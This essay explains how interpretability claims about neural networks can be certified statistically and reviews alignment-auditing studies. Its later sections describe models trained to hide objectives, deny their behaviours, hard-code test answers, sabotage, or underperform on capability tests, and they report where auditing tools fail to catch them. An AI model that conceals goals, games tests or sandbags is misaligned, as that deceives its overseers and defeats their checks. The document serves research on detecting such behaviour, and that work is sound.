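The behavioural view of safety seems correct for a system that never changes, but it is harder to apply to systems that developers keep modifying. We could not predict from a complete table of a model's replies how the model will behave after more training, just as a regulator could not predict from a complete table of loan decisions what will happen when the lender buys new data. Counting future training data as part of the input would make safety a matter of behaviour again, but it would no longer be a semantic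 trait of the current model, because two models that compute the same function today could respond differently to the same training.

Some rules are also about reasons, not risk. Suppose two loan officers refuse the same applicant, one because of the applicant's low income and the other because of the applicant's race. Normally they would decide some other applications differently, and the difference would appear in their records. If they would make the same decision on every possible application, no applicant would gain by choosing between them. Many people would still say that only the second officer had done something wrong.

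## Establishing by experiment how a network computes

If two loan officers make the same decision on every possible application, only evidence about how they decide can show that one of them acts on race. An examiner with white-box access to a neural network can record every internal state, but it is hard to find out which of the recorded numbers the network uses, and for what.

### Swapping internal states between two runs

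Suppose we think a network adds three numbers in two stages, and that one hidden unit holds the sum of the first two. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the unit's value. If we are right, it represents 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the unit's value with the recorded one.
3. Read the output. If the network uses the unit as we think, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If it ignores the unit, it outputs 6.

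Recording the unit without changing it would not show whether the network uses the unit, because it could hold the right sum on every input and still have an outgoing weight of zero.

Researchers call this test an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) sets out the theory behind it, in which an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the network's matching internal states.

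The same test works on language models. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". A researcher can run the model on the changed sentence, copy the outputs of a few attention heads at the last word, and paste them into a run on the original sentence. If the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", those heads carried the answer. The success rate of that set of heads is the share of sentence pairs on which the answer switches this way.

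### The minimum number of trials

A set of heads might succeed on the sentences a researcher tried and fail on others. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanism as the rule by which a system's states produce its next states, and a claim as a statement that some quantity calculated from the mechanism exceeds a threshold, such as "these heads have a success rate above 90%". A certificate is a rule for deciding, after each trial, whether to stop and assert the claim. The probability of asserting a false claim must be at most α (usually 0.05), whatever the mechanism and however long the experiment runs.

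The number of trials a certificate needs depends on how closely a mechanism that makes the claim false could imitate the true one. Every outcome is more or less probable under the true mechanism than under a given alternative. The logarithm of the ratio measures the evidence from that trial, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. For each way of dividing the trials among the available experiments, there is a falsifying alternative that is hardest to rule out. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against that alternative when we divide the trials in the best way:

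D* = max over w of the infimum over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes.

He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above α, even with unlimited trials. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. The logarithm is natural, so for α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3. They also give a procedure that approaches this minimum as α shrinks and doesn't require the mechanism to be known in advance.

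Suppose a set of heads has a success rate of 94% and the claim is that its rate exceeds 90%. The nearest falsifying mechanism has a rate of exactly 90%. A success is slightly more probable under the true rate, and a failure is less probable, so

D* = 0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

and the minimum is about 3/0.0102, or 293 interventions. The table compares minimums calculated this way with the number of interventions that three real certificates took. All three claims are that some small set of heads has a success rate above 90%.

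| Model and task | Measured success rate | Minimum on average | Interventions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, naming capitals | 98.3% | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, completing the sentence about the drink | 94.0% | 293 | 532 |
| SmolLM2 360M, naming capitals | 90.7% | About 10,800 | 14,093 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate and 90% roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. A limited number of interventions may therefore be inconclusive. For the model in the last row, no valid certificate could have more than a 32% chance of confirming the claim within 1,000 interventions.

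### Identical outputs and missing recordings

He and colleagues built two small networks whose outputs match exactly. In the first, each of four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and gets this right between 78% and 85% of the time. The second is a chain of four units in which each unit copies the one before it, with about 70% reliability. In both cases, the examiner sets an input unit, waits for two updates and reads an output unit.

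The chain's output matches the input if both copying steps are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. In the recurrent network, the starting states of the other three units cancel out over the two updates, so the output is again the input plus noise and matches the input with the same probability. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, the quantity one theory identifies with consciousness, while the chain has none.

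D* is zero for trials of this kind, so no number of them can establish that the recurrent network has any integrated information. Recording one internal unit, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

The outputs match only after two updates, so an examiner who could read them at other times could also use them to tell the networks apart. However, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart of this kind for any chosen delay, which makes the unfolding argument exact. The internal recordings distinguish the two implementations but provide no evidence that integrated information is consciousness.

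Seventeen trials are enough only if the examiner is choosing between two known networks. To certify a claim, the examiner has to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. Certifying that another four-unit network's integrated information exceeds 1.004 bits took about 53,000 trials, even though the wiring was known.

Being unable to record even one unit can make such a claim impossible to establish. Suppose the examiner can record only three of the four units, one update after each intervention. The fourth unit's reliability doesn't affect these recordings, but it affects integrated information. In one case, every value of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits fits the same data. A valid 95% confidence interval must contain each of those extremes at least 95% of the time, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. Its average width is therefore at least 0.9 × 1.13, or about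 1.02 bits, however much data the examiner collects. The integrated information of a four-unit system cannot exceed 1.21 bits.

Recording a second update helps if only one unit is hidden. If two are hidden, even an unlimited series of recordings can reveal only the product of their fidelities, where a fidelity of 1 means that a unit never errs and 0 means that it ignores its inputs. For example, fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 produce the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64. Setting one of the hidden units to a chosen value, even once per trial, distinguishes these cases. An examiner with all of a model's weights has no hidden units, but an outside auditor might have access to only some layers.

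### Claims that are true by a wide margin but hard to confirm

To calculate integrated information, we consider every way of cutting a system into parts, select the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, and report that cut's total damage. A tiny change in the system can switch the selected cut from one that severs three connections to one that severs ten. In one family of networks, the value then jumps from below 0.273 bits to above 0.870 bits.

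For a network just past the jump, the claim "more than 0.5 bits" is true with 0.39 bits to spare, but confirming it still takes a lot of testing because the claim is false for an almost identical network. The amount of testing needed grows as the inverse square of the distance to the jump. He and colleagues compared 5,241 true claims about random networks, all with more than 0.12 bits to spare, and found that one in a hundred needed at least 880 times as much testing as a typical one.

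The size of a circuit can jump in the same way. He and colleagues define it as the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the success rate of the best single head falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the circuit grows from one head to at least two, although the network has hardly changed.

They measured circuit size in Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 attention heads whose developers trained it ten times from different random starting points. All ten runs completed the sentences about the drink with 91% to 99% accuracy, but the circuits differed:

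| Heads in the smallest set found | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

The sizes in the first three rows are exact for the 1,000 sentence pairs tested. In the last run, no pair of heads was enough, but the search did not rule out every set of three or four.

Circuits also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints.

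These runs compute different functions, since their accuracies differ and each would continue other texts differently. Still, they show that an auditor cannot use a model's performance on a task to infer how many heads carry the answer. A circuit certified at one checkpoint may also be out of date by the next.

### False claims from small samples

Researchers commonly measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it directly with the threshold. He et al. tested this practice on six versions of GPT-2, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The false claims passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

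Sampling error explains a rate this high. A set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on at least 91 of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. A certificate avoids this error because testing continues until the evidence is strong enough. No certificate contained a claim of this kind in 3,600 simulated audits.

A half-point error in a circuit's success rate, such as 89.5% instead of 90%, may not matter to a developer in practice. It is more serious when someone reports the circuit's size, because a small error in the success rate can change the reported size from two heads to one.

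He and colleagues tested seven newer models, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks: completing the sentences, naming capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before starting the live experiment, they searched for promising sets of heads, estimated the success rates in a pilot study, and wrote down each claim and the number of interventions they predicted it would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

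The high success rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the claims. They registered a claim only if the pilot suggested it was true, and tested it only if they expected the test to fit the budget. The result therefore shows that the resources needed to confirm a probably true claim are predictable, not that most claims about circuits are true. The tasks also had one-word answers, and the interventions changed only the heads' outputs at the last word. Nobody has yet certified a comparable claim about how a model plans or decides whether to lie.

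### Why "enough" is cheaper to certify than "no fewer"

An examiner can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one such set. If they already suspect a particular set, they can use nearly all the trials to test it. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires evidence against every individual head and every pair.

The formula for D* reflects this difference. Suppose there are four candidate sets with success rates of 75%, 60%, 40% and 10%, and the claim is that none reaches 90%. At α = 0.05, ruling out the four sets separately takes at least 32, 10, 4 and 2 trials on average. The minimum for the whole claim is the sum, about 48, and D* is 0.0627. The best procedure runs 68% of its trials on the first set, whose success rate is closest to 90%. In simulations at the same α, a procedure that had to learn the best division of trials as it ran took about 220 trials. It came within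 7% of the minimum only when α was extremely small.

At a success threshold of 90%, Qwen2.5 3B needs exactly three heads to name capitals. Certifying that one set of three heads is enough took 100 interventions. Ruling out all the individual heads took 1,152, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took another 331,456. Two trials were enough to rule out most pairs, because a set with a 90% success rate would fail both only 1% of the time.

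The examiner does not need stronger evidence about each pair when there are many pairs. If the claim is false, at least one pair is enough, and the examiner can assert the claim only after wrongly ruling out that pair. A 5% chance of error for each pair therefore gives at most a 5% chance of error for the whole claim.

The positive claim does need a correction, because any one of many candidates could pass by luck. The correction is small if a search proposes the most promising candidates first. The first candidate gets half of the allowed error, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. Only trials made after the search proposes a candidate count as evidence for it. These models had up to 10²⁶ possible sets, but the size of the correction depends on how early the search proposes a good one.

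These comparisons leave out the compute used for searching. The searches and pilot studies used about 8 million interventions, while the 220 certificates used 340,000. Each search intervention took less compute because it reused stored activations.

### When several explanations pass the test

A certificate limits the chance of making a false claim about a mechanism, but several descriptions of a network can be true at once. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for cases where two explanations of the same behaviour both meet the usual standards. They considered two approaches: finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, and starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for internal states that match its steps.

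Neither approach gave a unique answer. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation. Several algorithms passed the intervention tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a proposal to require explanations to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least rule out some candidates.

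This limits what "the circuit" can mean, but some narrower questions still have one answer. In each of five GPT-2 models that He and colleagues studied, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads had a success rate above 90%. With a lower threshold or larger sets of heads, there could be several.

Researchers face a different problem when they look for an algorithm's variables in combinations of units instead of in individual heads. They need a map from the network's internal states to those variables, and they usually require it to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any network to any algorithm.

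Suppose a network has a different hidden state for each input. We could label each state with the value an algorithm's variable would have for that input. To "set the variable to 9", we would switch to a state labelled 9, chosen so that the output agrees with the algorithm. The network would pass the test, but only because the labels already contain the algorithm's answers. With enough freedom in choosing the labels and states, we could find a running total in a network that uses the formula n(n+1)/2.

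Requiring a linear map rules out such tricks, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If they sometimes don't, a correct explanation could fail the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against how well it fits. Before the experiment, an examiner can still state which maps are allowed, and then report the result as relative to that choice. Interchange interventions on whole heads need no map, but they can only support claims about whole heads.

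### Auditors with and without internal access

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may not need a unique explanation of the network, only a recording or an intervention that suggests something to test. Researchers have measured how much such evidence helps by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The planted behaviours show up in the outputs on some inputs, so these experiments treat the internals as evidence about a semantic trait and do not test claims about mechanism.

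In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four human teams to find a model's hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as exploiting known biases in the automated graders used to train chatbots, and concealing that it does so. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (which split a network's activations into features that people can often interpret), searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

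That result favours broader access, but it does not show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

AI auditors can repeat the game many times. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an AI agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing its training data and inspecting its internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on an early guess. Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were important to success. In one run, an agent used the model's internals to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed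 this by chatting with it. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so these rates may overestimate success on other models.

Larger experiments have been less favourable to internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 behaviours and to deny it when asked. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI investigator could chat with each model, usually had one extra tool, and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

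| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that begins with chosen words, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

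Without the helper model, the three black-box tools in the middle of the table did no better than plain chat, because the investigator seldom used them well.

The value of the five white-box tools, which examine a model's internals, depended on how the developers had trained the model. The tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had received only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. After the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did worse with the tools, by 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points on average. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would output if an intermediate layer were its last, added little for any type of model.

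Individual cases varied more. The plain investigator identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two black-box tools reached 15. No internal tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Having the model write users' messages helped, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

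The investigator caused some of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheats on programming problems by writing answers that work only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoders found features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those. Better investigators might therefore get more from the same tools. Investigators can also miss black-box evidence in this way, so it is hard to say which kind of access would benefit more from better investigators.

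Black-box tools may also succeed often when a behaviour is hidden, because the model may reveal it in its explanations. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this with 720 small models. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explain their rule truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently describe a different rule. An AI auditor sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and then predicts its other decisions.

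When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input would change the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, while gradients better reflected which facts affected the decision.

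The logit lens may have done poorly partly because training had damaged the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some of the *Pando* models had lost much of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. They used a less damaging method to retrain 80 of them to follow the same rules. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help an auditor recover its rule. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool's failure on a damaged model is weak evidence of how it would do on a normal one.

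Behaviour alone can be enough to identify a saboteur that makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor correctly sorted five models into three saboteurs and two harmless ones within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts per model that an automated agent had produced. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, some of which contained reasoning about a goal of sabotage, and it was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of them. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything from auditors, so the result is weak evidence about models that would behave well whenever they suspected a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to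 catch models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

All these experiments use behaviours that researchers planted, usually by training on a narrow set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours would also help find natural ones. Narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.
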